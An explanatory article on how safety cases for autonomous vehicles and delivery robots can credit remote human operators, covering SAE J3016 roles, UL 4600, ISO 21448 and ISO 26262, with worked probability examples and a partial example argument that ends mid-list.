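# Crediting remote human operators as a risk control in safety cases for autonomous systems

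## What does it mean to credit a remote operator in a safety case?

Companies that run driverless cars, delivery robots and drones have staff who can advise, drive or stop the machines from a distance. Anyone who can do any of these things is a remote operator, whatever their job title. To show that a machine is safe enough for a particular use, a company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The company may describe remote operators there simply as part of the service. It takes credit for them when it also gives them as a reason why the risk is low, and the credit is the reduction in risk that it attributes to them.

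Remote operators are common. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey opened an investigation into them and wrote to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. His office's report describes workers who remotely help self-driving cars through difficult situations, and it lists safety first among the concerns this raises.

A sidewalk delivery robot is a simple example. At a street crossing, it stops at the curb, sends video to a remote operator, and requests permission to cross. Real robots work in much the same way. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, covers a fleet of over 2,000 robots and lists intersection crossings among the situations where remote supervisors may assist. The need used to be greater. In MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (2018), an engineer at Starship Technologies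 said its robots could cross half of roads unaided. The robot in the example is hypothetical, and the probabilities attached to it below are invented.

### Hazards, risks and the argument

The vocabulary comes from safety standards, which define it slightly differently. In ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, harm is physical injury to people, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares these definitions with those of two newer standards. ISO 21448 adds hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the sensors or the specification are inadequate. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, replaces harm with loss, which also includes damage to property and the environment.

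One hazard is that the delivery robot rolls off the curb into a cyclist's path. This could happen because the camera has failed, or because a working camera cannot pick out a dark bicycle in the rain.

The choice of definition determines what a company has to count. On March 24, 2026, a Coco Robotics robot hit a bus shelter in Chicago. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that a company vice president attributed the crash to poor light and a remote operator's decision to take the robot through the shelter. Nobody was hurt, so there was no harm under the ISO 26262 definition, but under UL 4600 the damaged shelter is a loss and has to be counted.

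A risk control is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as low speed or the brake on Serve's robots that engages automatically when the power fails. A person who sees the cyclist and tells the robot to wait is also a risk control, at least in principle. The risk left after all the controls is the residual risk, which the company compares with an acceptance criterion fixed beforehand. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) gives a maximum number of incidents per hour as an example of such a criterion.

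The safety case has been traced back to 1989, when rules on major accident hazards began to require British chemical sites to argue in writing that they had dealt with their dangers. A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence, and a rationale that explains why the evidence supports the claims. A broad claim is split into narrower ones until each rests directly on some evidence. For the robot, the top claim might be that it has no more than one collision per ten million crossings. The narrower claims would be that it always stops at the curb, that it sends a request when it should, and that the person who answers can see the whole street. Brake tests would support the claim about stopping, but logs and staged trials would have to support the claims about the request and the person.

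A safety argument that credits a remote operator is inductive, so good evidence supports the conclusion without proving it. Wagner and Carlan distinguish a valid argument, whose premises would support the conclusion if they were true, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. Credit for a remote operator is a premise, so the argument can be valid and the system still dangerous if the person is slower or less attentive than assumed. The premise can also become outdated. Serve buys some of its remote piloting from outside vendors, including service centers abroad. If a company changed vendors or gave each worker more robots, it would change what its old evidence had measured. Wagner and Carlan warn that a safety case that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety.

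### Three statements about remote staff

A company credits its remote staff when it says that they lower risk, whether or not it states by how much. Saying only that they keep the service running is not credit.

For driverless cars, remote operators are usually described as helping to keep the service running. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, separates remote assistance from remote driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes its definition of remote assistance as information or advice given "to facilitate trip continuation", a purpose that does not concern harm. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) similarly describes remote staff who answer specific requests from the vehicle but do not monitor it continuously, and whose advice the driving system may reject. About 70 of them were on duty at any time for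 a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

Serve goes further, telling investors that mostly automated machines can rely on occasional human support, especially for safety-critical decisions with serious consequences. Serve is claiming that people lower risk, but it gives no figure. In the same filing, however, it also says it believes that robots which rely primarily on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because humans make errors. If a company wrote that remote staff prevent nine of every ten collisions that its robots would otherwise have at crossings, an engineer could put that number into a risk calculation. A claim without a figure may help to show that the company took reasonable care, but it cannot close a gap between an estimated risk and a numerical target.

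A reader can tell the service statement from credit by removing the remote staff from the argument and checking whether the top claim still holds. If it does, the company has taken no credit for them, and a day when nobody answers causes late deliveries at worst.

Under this test, some companies that believe they have made only the service statement are also relying on remote workers for safety. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and Widen's co-author, argues in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that these workers have a role in safety because they carry out parts of the driving task, such as deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he argues that a remote person has this role if their decision can hurt someone on the road, even if they have no remote steering wheel. If the car would have driven past the children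 at the bus unless the worker answered correctly, its safety depended on that answer.

A safety case can also credit remote operators through its data. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out Waymo's method and sensibly treats the whole ride-hailing service as the thing to assess, with remote assistance among its support functions, even though the vehicle performs the entire driving task. But a collision record from a service with remote staff on duty already includes their effect, good or bad, so a company that used the record to argue for the safety of the vehicle alone would be crediting those staff without saying so.

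### The intervention chain

How much a remote operator can contribute to safety depends on what the machine would do without them. If the robot at the curb always waits for an answer, a dead phone network leaves it standing there while the cyclist rides past. An operator who tells that robot to go removes no danger from the road and may add some. But if the robot would otherwise decide for itself and sometimes get it wrong, the same operator may prevent a collision. A claim of credit therefore needs a stated baseline, which should be what the machine would really do if the operator were not there.

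Waiting can also be harmful. Koopman and Widen note that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. In many such incidents, the vehicle made no dangerous movement but had immobilized itself in the wrong place. Nobody showed conclusively that any of the incidents injured a person, but the delays were themselves a risk. Serve's listed business risks include a smaller version of this problem, in which a robot blocks a curb ramp that someone in a wheelchair needs.

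Suppose the robot stops in the middle of the crossing. A van has parked across the ramp on the far side, the software finds no path, and the pedestrian signal has a few seconds left. If nobody acts, the robot will be standing in moving traffic and a cyclist will hit it. Safety engineers call this a demand, meaning an event that leads to harm unless a protective measure works. Here the protective measure is a remote operator who tells the robot to back up, and five things have to happen for that to work.

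1. The need is detected. Either the robot's software recognizes that it is in trouble and sends a request, or a person who is watching notices. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, insists that the vehicle must ask whenever the risk calls for it, even if the requests make efficiency figures look worse. There is commercial pressure the other way, since every request uses up labor, and Serve describes labor as the largest cost of delivery.
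2. The link works. Video has to reach the desk and the command has to get back. Serve's filing mentions power failures, congested internet connections and increased latency among the things that could disrupt its outside vendors.
3. A person answers in time. Someone with the right training must be free, and free before the light changes.
4. The person decides correctly. In 2022 a Serve robot crossed the tape into a Los Angeles crime scene because its supervisor believed that someone was waving it through, as a company spokesperson told Gizmodo. The link was up and the person was paying attention. The judgment was wrong.
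5. The machine obeys. Serve's robots override a supervisor's command if it would put them at risk of a collision. That is a sensible guard against bad commands, but a robot that can refuse a bad command can also refuse a good one, if its sensors mistake a shadow for an obstacle.

Koopman's (2026) slides on remote assistance for robotaxis divide the process a little differently. The sequence starts with a vehicle that detects the problem and reduces its own risk before calling for help. It ends with an assistant who has gained situational awareness and has the authority to act, or can pass the matter to someone who does. Authority is easy to forget, but a worker who needs a supervisor's approval to move the robot can't respond in time if the supervisor is unavailable.

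Write $D$ for detection of the need, $L$ for a working link, $A$ for an answer in time, $C$ for a correct decision and $M$ for a machine that obeys. The chance of a successful intervention, $P(S)$, is the product of the chances of the steps, each one conditional on the steps before it:

$$P(S) = P(D)\cdot P(L\mid D)\cdot P(A\mid D,L)\cdot P(C\mid D,L,A)\cdot P(M\mid D,L,A,C)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If the five values are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.99, their product is about 0.87, so the intervention fails roughly 13 times in 100 even though each value is at least 0.95. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if the control room answers too late half the time, the intervention succeeds at most half the time, however reliable the link is.

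The conditions matter because the steps are not independent. Rain that confuses the robot's software may also blur the operator's video, and then the operator's chance of deciding correctly when the robot needs help is lower than their average on a dry day. Multiplying averages from ordinary operation would overstate the chance that every step succeeds.

All five values also have to describe demands, which are rare, and routine requests can hide how rare they are. In the curb example, if one request in a thousand comes when a cyclist is approaching, an operator who always presses "go" without looking is right in 99.9% of cases and prevents no collisions. A company that used that accuracy as its credit would be claiming a thousandfold reduction in risk from an operator who provides none.

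### What hangs on the number

Suppose that, without remote help, a robot would get stuck in the road and cause a collision once per million crossings, and that the top claim allows one collision per ten million. The robot misses its target by a factor of ten. If the company credits its remote staff with a success rate of 0.95, the estimate falls to 0.5 collisions per ten million crossings and the robot goes into service. With the 0.87 worked out above, the estimate is about 1.3, and the robot stays in the depot or the company keeps it away from that kind of crossing until the software improves.

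Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports more than 125,000 road crossings a day, or about 46 million a year. At that volume, the invented target would allow four or five collisions a year. A safety case that assumes remote staff succeed 95% of the time predicts two or three. If they actually succeed only half the time, there will be about 23, and the company will have approved the service based on a safety case that showed it comfortably within the target.

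Remote staff can also add risk, because a wrong command can send a machine into danger it would otherwise have avoided. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case similar to the robot at the curb. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped and prompted its remote staff to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and other drivers passed the bus too.

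With $\lambda$ for the rate of demands and $w$ for the rate at which wrong commands cause harm that would not otherwise have happened, the rate of harm with remote staff in place is

$$\lambda\,(1-P(S)) + w$$

Process engineers call the factor $1-P(S)$ the probability of failure on demand. Without the staff the rate would be $\lambda$, so the staff reduce it by $\lambda P(S) - w$. If $w$ is greater than $\lambda P(S)$, they increase it. In the robot example, where the success rate is 0.95, one harmful command per ten million crossings raises the estimate from half a collision to one and a half, which is over the limit again.

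## What may a remote human do under the SAE driving automation definitions?

The SAE levels classify driving automation by what the software does and what it leaves to a person, so the level a company claims for its car, such as Level 4, restricts what it can credit its remote staff with. The levels come from SAE J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an engineering association, wrote the April 2021 edition jointly with ISO, the international standards body. *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among the main changes. No newer edition has replaced the 2021 one. ISO's technically equivalent *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is still in its first edition, and DIN, the German standards body, lists a successor project that began in August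 2023.

J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads open to the public. It does not strictly apply to sidewalk robots or drones, although the same questions about who does what arise for them.

### The driving task and the fallback

In J3016, the dynamic driving task is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. Watching the surroundings includes classifying objects, such as telling a paper bag from a rock. Choosing a destination is not part of the task.

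An ADS performs this whole task, but below Level 5 it does so only within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its maker designed it, such as certain streets in dry weather. The fallback is the response when a failure prevents reliable driving or the vehicle leaves its domain. A person can perform the fallback by continuing to drive or by stopping the vehicle. An ADS performs it by reaching a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might park on the shoulder or stop in its lane, so a car stopped in fast traffic at night can be in a minimal risk condition and still be in danger.

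Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving inside the domain | ADS | ADS |
| Fallback | A fallback-ready user, in the vehicle or remote | ADS |
| What the ADS does when it fails or reaches the edge of its domain | Sends a request to intervene, usually driving on for at least several seconds | Brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition |
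| If no person responds | The vehicle may have a separate function that stops it in its lane, which J3016 does not count as fallback | The ADS still reaches a minimal risk condition |
| Remote roles while the ADS is driving | Remote fallback-ready user | Remote assistant or dispatcher |

Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they are still Level 3 if they need a person when there is no clear shoulder.

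A remote driver performs part or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time without sitting at the vehicle's own controls, and has the authority to overrule the ADS. Remote assistance is help given when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS continues to perform the complete driving task throughout.

A remote fallback-ready user waits to take over from a Level 3 system and becomes a remote driver when they do. They must be receptive, meaning able to notice a request to take over and turn their attention to it. They must also notice obvious failures for which the ADS may send no request, such as a burst tire. A person in the car would feel it pull to one side, but Koopman points out that remote drivers cannot feel bumps and shakes. A company that relies on a remote fallback-ready user therefore has to show how that person would notice such a failure.

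### What a Level 4 claim rules out

Suppose a Level 4 car loses a steering computer on a long bridge with no shoulder. The company's safety case argues that the risk is acceptable because a remote operator will steer the car to the far end. The argument depends on the operator, so the operator is performing the fallback. At Level 4, the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever one is necessary, so the safety case contradicts the company's claimed level. Under J3016, a feature that relies on a remote fallback-ready user even occasionally is Level 3.

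The company could call the feature Level 3 and show that the operator is reliable enough. It could also keep the car off the bridge, install a backup computer that can drive it to the end, or let the car stop in its lane on the bridge. Stopping there satisfies the definition, but the safety case then has to include the risk that another vehicle hits the car.

Remote staff can reduce this risk without affecting the automation level. If the chance of a collision is proportional to how long the car stands there, staff who get it moved in 4 minutes instead of 20 cut that chance by 80%. J3016 gives a similar example in which a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a campus parks itself at the roadside after a failure and a remote driver then takes it back to its yard. A Level 4 safety case can credit remote staff for what they do after the vehicle has stopped itself.

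The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it, so the level is not evidence that the vehicle can stop itself. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it on public roads, but the safety case for those test drives has to credit the test driver. Some failures also fall outside the fallback. If a total loss of power disables the ADS, the vehicle may have a separate function that stops it wherever it is, and the safety case has to cover that possibility too.

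### A bag, a drawn path and a steering wheel

In one of J3016's examples of remote assistance, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The car stopped without help, so the safety case does not need to credit the worker with preventing a collision. It does have to count the times when a worker mistakes something solid for a bag, because those errors add risk.

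Suppose the car cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and the remote worker draws a path around them for it to follow. J3016 also treats this as remote assistance, provided the ADS still does all the driving. If a construction worker steps onto the path, the ADS has to detect them and brake.

A company might instead suppress the car's obstacle detection so that it can squeeze between the cones, and expect the person at the desk to press stop if anyone appears. That person is then completing the driving task. J3016 describes a driver who stands outside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, releasing it if a dog runs into the way. This person is a remote driver, and the parking feature is Level 2, the level at which a person must supervise continuously. Drawing the same path can therefore be advising a Level 4 car or supervising a Level 2 one, depending on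 whether the car or the person watches for hazards.

A remote person who steers is always a remote driver. Driving the car away after it has reached a minimal risk condition is consistent with Level 4. If the car needed the person to reach that condition, the person was a remote fallback-ready user and the feature is Level 3. A Level 4 system may also let a remote driver choose to take over the fallback, as long as the ADS could have performed it alone.

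### The dispute over advice

In *Advice, not control*, Waymo says that its service does not rely on remote drivers. The committee that wrote J3016 avoided using "control" in this way because the word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. It prefers to ask who performs the driving task.

Waymo told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task and that a remote worker's answer is just one more input. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it, and that an accelerator pedal is also just one input.

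J3016 gives each side some support. Classifying objects is part of the driving task, and someone who performs only part of that task in real time can be a remote driver. A worker who tells a car that the traffic light is green seems to fit. But J3016 also excludes anyone who merely communicates driving conditions to the ADS, such as a police officer who tells it over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign. The worker with the empty bag also classifies an object, and J3016 calls that assistance, so Waymo has the better argument about the label.

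Koopman also suggests that Waymo's cars may revert to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while they wait for help. J3016 allows a vehicle to change levels during a trip, but a Level 2 driver supervises the system the whole time it is engaged, whereas a Waymo worker answers a question without monitoring the car.

Koopman's stronger argument is the harm test, under which anyone whose answer can hurt a road user has a safety role, whatever the SAE level. Remote answers can change what the car does, since otherwise there would be no reason to request them. Koopman recounts that in January 2024 a remote operator gave a Waymo car an incorrect command and it went through a red light. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, though no injuries were reported. Waymo's system can reject advice, but it did not reject this command or the Austin agent's wrong answer about the school bus.

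A company that accepts Koopman's argument has to count its workers' mistakes, which are the term $w$ in the formula for the rate of harm. Before it can claim any credit for the workers, it still needs separate evidence that they remove risk.

### Koopman's six roles

Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, proposes to replace the choice between "driver" and "assistant" with six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely:

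- An operator continuously controls at least one aspect of the machine's movement, such as steering.
- A supervisor watches the machine and must step in even if it sends no request.
- A decider answers a specific question from the machine, such as whether a light is red.
- A responder deals with an open-ended incident, such as a stuck car or a crash scene.
- A standby worker waits to take on another role and has to stay alert enough to do so in time.
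- A maintainer charges, cleans, checks and repairs the machine.

At Waymo, the workers who answer queries from the car are deciders, and members of the US-based Event Response Team, who coordinate with emergency crews and manage the aftermath of collisions, are responders. Koopman stresses that these roles do not depend on the SAE levels, since a Level 4 service may need people in all of them.

For a safety case, the most useful distinction is between supervisors, who are supposed to notice problems the machine has missed, and deciders, who hear about a problem only if the machine detects it. If a car classifies a red light as green with high confidence, it sends no question, and the decider has no chance to correct it. The company therefore can't credit deciders with preventing that kind of error, however accurate their answers are.

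The harm test is broad, because a maintainer who calibrates a camera badly can also cause a crash, and nobody would call that person a driver. Koopman accepts this breadth, since he assigns safety responsibilities to maintainers too. He claims that each role needs care suited to it, and that who should be accountable for mistakes is a separate question.

### The industry's guidance

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program affiliated with SAE, published *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) to clear up the confusion between remote assistance and remote driving. The document gives examples of events that may prompt a call for help and data the remote worker might use. According to Koopman's summary, it separates remote work with vehicles (driving, monitoring, dispatching and assisting) from remote work with people, such as passengers, the police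 and other road users. The computer keeps driving while it receives assistance.

Koopman objects to the statement in the document about remote assistance that "it cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (dynamic driving task). As a definition, this is consistent with J3016, which does not class a person who performs the driving task in real time as an assistant. But an assistant's mistake can still hurt someone, as the red-light case shows. Koopman thinks the industry concludes from the document that such mistakes are harmless when it claims that remote assistants have no real responsibility for safety.

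In an earlier interview, reported in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman took the document to mean that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation. On that reading, frequent calls for help would be a business problem, not a safety problem, and the danger would come from a car that needed help and did not call. Failing to call is dangerous, but frequent calls are also a safety problem unless wrong answers are harmless. If one answer in 10,000 sends a car into danger, a fleet that asks twice as many similar questions will have twice as many such events.

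In August 2026, AVSC announced a second best practice, on training and human factors (AVSC, 2026). It covers the qualification and assessment of remote assistants, recurrent and remedial training, interface design and staff well-being. AVSC presents it as support for "safe and reliable operation", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that remote assistants don't affect safety. Following this voluntary guidance could make correct decisions more likely, but a company would still have to measure how often its own staff decide correctly.

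The vocabulary from the UK standards body, BSI (2023), is more explicit. It adapts J3016's definition of remote assistance and excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. But it lists safety, along with trip continuation and comfort, as something remote assistance supports. This fits the example of the car on the bridge, where remote staff have no part in stopping the car but can shorten the time it spends in the lane.

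### A classification without safety requirements

J3016 assigns roles but does not set requirements for how well anyone must perform them. Its levels are not a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. According to SAE International, a feature that sometimes relies on a remote fallback-ready user does not meet the definition of Level 4, but this does not by itself make it "non-compliant" or "unsafe". A Level 3 service with attentive remote staff could have fewer collisions than a Level 4 service whose cars often stop in dangerous places.

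The roles also describe what a person is supposed to do, whether or not they do it. In J3016's example, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the fallback-ready user. The same would be true of a fallback-ready user asleep at a remote desk. J3016 gives no figure for how often or how quickly a fallback-ready user must respond, so a company that credits one in its safety case needs another source for those figures and the evidence behind them.

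## What do UL 4600 and ISO 21448 require of an argument that relies on people?

Like J3016, the main safety standards for driverless vehicles give no figures for how well remote staff must perform. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, and ISO 21448 leaves each company to set its own acceptance criterion. Both standards set out what a safety argument must cover. UL 4600 excludes credit for people who drive or supervise the vehicle, while ISO 21448 covers any remote person whose actions could create a hazard.

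### UL 4600 and human roles

The US standards organization UL (2023) published the third and current edition of UL 4600 in March 2023. The standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address and leaves the choice of technology to the company. Much of it consists of lists of conditions, risks and pitfalls, which UL calls prompt elements. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, describes it in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* as a list of "Did you think of that?" items. The company has to consider every item and argue that the risk is acceptable. If it excludes a situation from the vehicle's operational design domain, it has to argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk.

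UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive with no human supervision and no expectation that a person will intervene in normal operation. According to UL, one purpose of the standard is to address the absence of a human operator who would respond to faults. Its scope therefore excludes any credit for a person's contribution to the driving task, whether that person is a safety driver or a "human teleoperator". It also excludes the operator's alertness and situational awareness, and the design of their screens. A company must still show that the vehicle responds properly to remote commands and transmits its data properly.

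UL gives the example of a vehicle that hands control to a qualified driver with ten seconds' warning. The company has to show that the vehicle always gives the full ten seconds and that the brake pedal then works. The standard does not cover whether ten seconds is long enough.

UL 4600 does not prohibit claims about matters outside its scope. A company may claim, for example, that its remote drivers prevent nine in ten collisions, but conformity with the standard does not support that claim.

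UL 4600 requires more for people in other roles. The safety case has to identify what they contribute, such as inspecting the vehicle or interpreting its signals. It also has to identify the interface devices they use and show that these are suitable. UL 4600 does not specify how a company ensures that people do their jobs acceptably, but training and licensing count only to the degree that they provide "objective evidence of abilities". A certificate of attendance would therefore be weak support for crediting a remote worker, and a test in which the worker had to find people hidden in video scenes would be much stronger.

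UL 4600's treatment of remote assistants depends on the dispute described earlier over whether they perform part of the driving task. If they do, as Koopman argues, any credit for their decisions is outside the standard. If they don't, as Waymo argues, they have a non-driving role, and the safety case has to identify and support their contribution. The industry's preferred label therefore brings more of the assistant's work into the standard. This reading is an inference from the standard's scope, which does not mention remote assistants by name.

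UL 4600 applies to a vehicle that travels from one defined state to another without human intervention, although a person may choose the states, as a passenger does when entering a destination. A car that stops in traffic and waits for an answer from a remote operator fits this description only if the stop counts as the end of one operation and the answer as the start of another. That reading is strained if the cars routinely ask for help in the middle of a trip.

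In UL 4600, the "item" is everything the safety case covers, including services and support processes that affect safety. Koopman and Widen note that the standard highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole item, whereas ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this. For remote staff, this means counting the harm from their wrong answers in the same total as the collisions they prevent.

The standard also covers field data, updates and changes to operations over the vehicle's life. For example, a company could count how often a car brakes for a person within five seconds of an operator approving a restart. A rise in that count would weaken the company's claim about its operators.

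One of UL's examples suggests how a safety case could handle a control room outage. In the example, a company excludes snow from its operational design domain but must still argue that a car caught in unexpected snow can stop in its lane, and that this will happen rarely enough for the added risk to be acceptable. A company could make the same argument for cars that lose remote support, if it has evidence of how often that happens.

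Under UL 4600, an independent assessor audits the safety case for completeness and traceability. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor may work for the company, and the assessment report gives the degree of conformity without disclosing the safety case. Someone outside the company could therefore read that a robotaxi conforms to UL 4600 without learning how heavily its safety case relies on remote staff.

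### ISO 21448 and hazards without a breakdown

ISO 21448 deals with hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which ISO (2022) defines as gaps in the specification or limits in performance. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behavior. For the delivery robot at the curb, a dark bicycle in the rain could be a triggering condition.

ISO 21448 gives the example of a Level 2 car with a camera that checks whether the driver is attentive. Harm occurs only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly, another stops the camera from detecting inattention, and the driver is inattentive. The same analysis could apply to a remote supervisor who is looking at another screen while the attention check at the desk fails.

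The scope of ISO 21448 expressly includes remote operation or assistance, and communication with a back office, if they can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard. This is close to Koopman's harm test. A company that follows the standard has to analyze a remote worker's wrong answer whether the company classes that answer as driving or as advice. The standard also covers hazards caused by a poorly designed interface that leaves its user confused, overloaded or inattentive.

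ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. The summary by GlobalSpec (2022), a catalog of standards, distinguishes direct misuse, which could lead straight to hazardous behavior, from indirect misuse, which prevents the driver from controlling such behavior. Deliberate abuse, such as using a fake hand to fool a steering wheel sensor, is out of scope. The wording refers to drivers, so applying it to remote staff extends it. If it were extended, approving a restart without looking would be direct misuse, and leaving the desk while supervising a car would be indirect misuse. Using a device that moves the mouse to feign attention would be abuse, which the company would have to deal with outside the standard.

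A vehicle's response to a lost connection can itself be a functional insufficiency. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) analyzes a remotely driven car on a straight city street with a human-driven car behind it. When the connection drops, the remotely driven car immediately brakes hard, as specified, to avoid leaving its lane or hitting the car in front, and the car behind cannot avoid hitting it. The paper treats the connection loss as a triggering condition and the braking strategy as the insufficiency. Because the event is neither harmless nor generally controllable, the paper concludes that ISO 21448 applies. This interpretation of the standard is persuasive because the car did exactly what its designers specified.

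Remote assistance involves a similar problem. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that a situation the ADS cannot manage could already involve unreasonable risk. If so, the safety case has to explain what keeps the risk acceptable until a remote operator responds.

ISO 21448 could admit a remote person as a way of reducing risk, since its measures include modifying the system, restricting its function, handing over authority and addressing misuse. For example, a car that can't measure the depth of water in an underpass could stop and hand the decision to a remote operator. It is reasonable to read this as "handing over authority" because the standard's scope covers remote users, but the company would need evidence that operators judge water depth better than the software does.

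The company would then have to test the combination in known scenarios, look for unknown ones, and compare the remaining risk with its acceptance criterion. ISO's example criteria include one accident in a certain number of kilometers, derived from traffic statistics. Remote staff can contribute to this work even if the company doesn't credit them as a risk control, because engineers can examine each scene that led to a request for help for new triggering conditions. Records of these requests would also be useful for monitoring after release, which is covered by a clause added in the 2022 edition. The standard may change again, because the identical British edition, BSI's *BS ISO 21448* (2022), is under review.

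### Why ISO 26262's controllability rating does not transfer

ISO 26262 already credits human reactions. For each hazardous event, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm, which the standard calls controllability. These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorously the company must develop the system.

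Controllability ranges from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. The standard's guidance uses C1 when at least 99% of drivers or other people in traffic could usually avoid the harm, C2 when at least 90% could, and C3 for anything lower. At the highest severity and exposure, a C3 event is rated ASIL D and a C1 event ASIL B. A steering system therefore needs less rigorous development if nearly any driver could correct a fault in it than if most drivers could not.

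These percentages describe people who are already present. A remote operator sees delayed video and may be busy with another car or have no connection at all. Suppose a remote operator could correct 99% of steering faults when watching the right car over a working link, but those conditions hold only 90% of the time. The operator would then control about 89% of the faults, which falls into C3 and gives no reduction. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) makes a related distinction, describing the vehicle's safety concept as safeguarding remote operation and not an in-vehicle driver.

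Crediting a remote operator can also make the hazard rating circular. ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate hazards without counting the item's own safety mechanisms, because the rating determines how good those mechanisms must be. Koopman and Widen treat a driverless vehicle's support infrastructure as part of the item, while accepting that other interpretations are possible. On their interpretation, the company still has to specify the control room and its link. If engineers rated a steering fault as C1 because an operator can stop the car, they would relax the requirements on the steering by relying on a link whose own requirements had not yet been set.

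ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of "the persons involved", so its text does not expressly exclude a remote operator. The case against counting one is inferred from how the rating works. Koopman and Widen call controllability only "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) applied ISO 26262 to a Level 4 vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders without human supervision, and attributed the exceptionally high demands on the system to that lack of supervision.

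The argument can still rely on people outside the vehicle. In the lost-connection example, the only person who might react is the driver of the car behind, who has no chance to do so.

### ISO/TS 5083 and assumptions outside the vehicle

ISO/TS 5083, which ISO (2025) published in April, gives guidance and requirements for designing, testing and operating automated driving systems (ADS). None of its headings mentions remote operation, but one section covers design, prerequisites and assumptions external to the ADS, with the organization of a robotaxi service as an example. Another covers verifying and confirming external aspects. The document also covers field monitoring and change management after release.

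A remote operator who helps a Level 4 car is external to the automated driving system (ADS), so the natural reading is that a company should record the operator's contribution as an external assumption and then confirm it. For example, if the safety case assumes that operators answer within 30 seconds, the company would have to measure response times in the actual control room. On this reading, the company would also have to assess any staffing cut before making it.

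Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, recommend combining UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083. UL 4600 supplies claims about the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes, and ISO/TS 5083 adds risk criteria, layered verification and monitoring after release. Even together, they leave the company to decide how good its remote staff have to be. ISO already has a working draft of a replacement for ISO/TS 5083.

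One standard, ISO 7856 (ISO, 2025), does set performance requirements for remote support, but only for low-speed automated vehicles. It does not cover a robotaxi on a fast road. It covers remote monitoring, remote assistance and, under very limited conditions, remote driving. It specifies when each must be activated, what data the vehicle and the support facility must exchange, and how to test performance. Even for a slow shuttle, passing the tests would show that the support works as specified, but the company would still have to estimate how many injuries the support prevents.

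### A worked argument

Suppose a driverless car stops to let out a passenger, who drops a phone and crouches in front of the bumper to pick it up. The car's software loses track of the passenger and classifies the path as clear. The company's safety case claims that a remote operator prevents unsafe restarts.

The baseline here is a car that would otherwise restart on its own software's judgment. The argument might look like this:

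The top claim is that, after a stop, the car does not move off while a person is in its path, because a remote operator must approve the restart.

1. The car stays still until it receives an approval.
   - It stays still if the link drops or the software reboots.
   - An approval expires within seconds, so the car cannot act on an old one.
2. The operator can see the whole space into which the car will move.
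   - The cameras cover the ground directly in front of the bumper.
   - The picture is recent enough when the operator decides.
3. The operator refuses approval when a person is there.
   - The operator has time to look, and does look.
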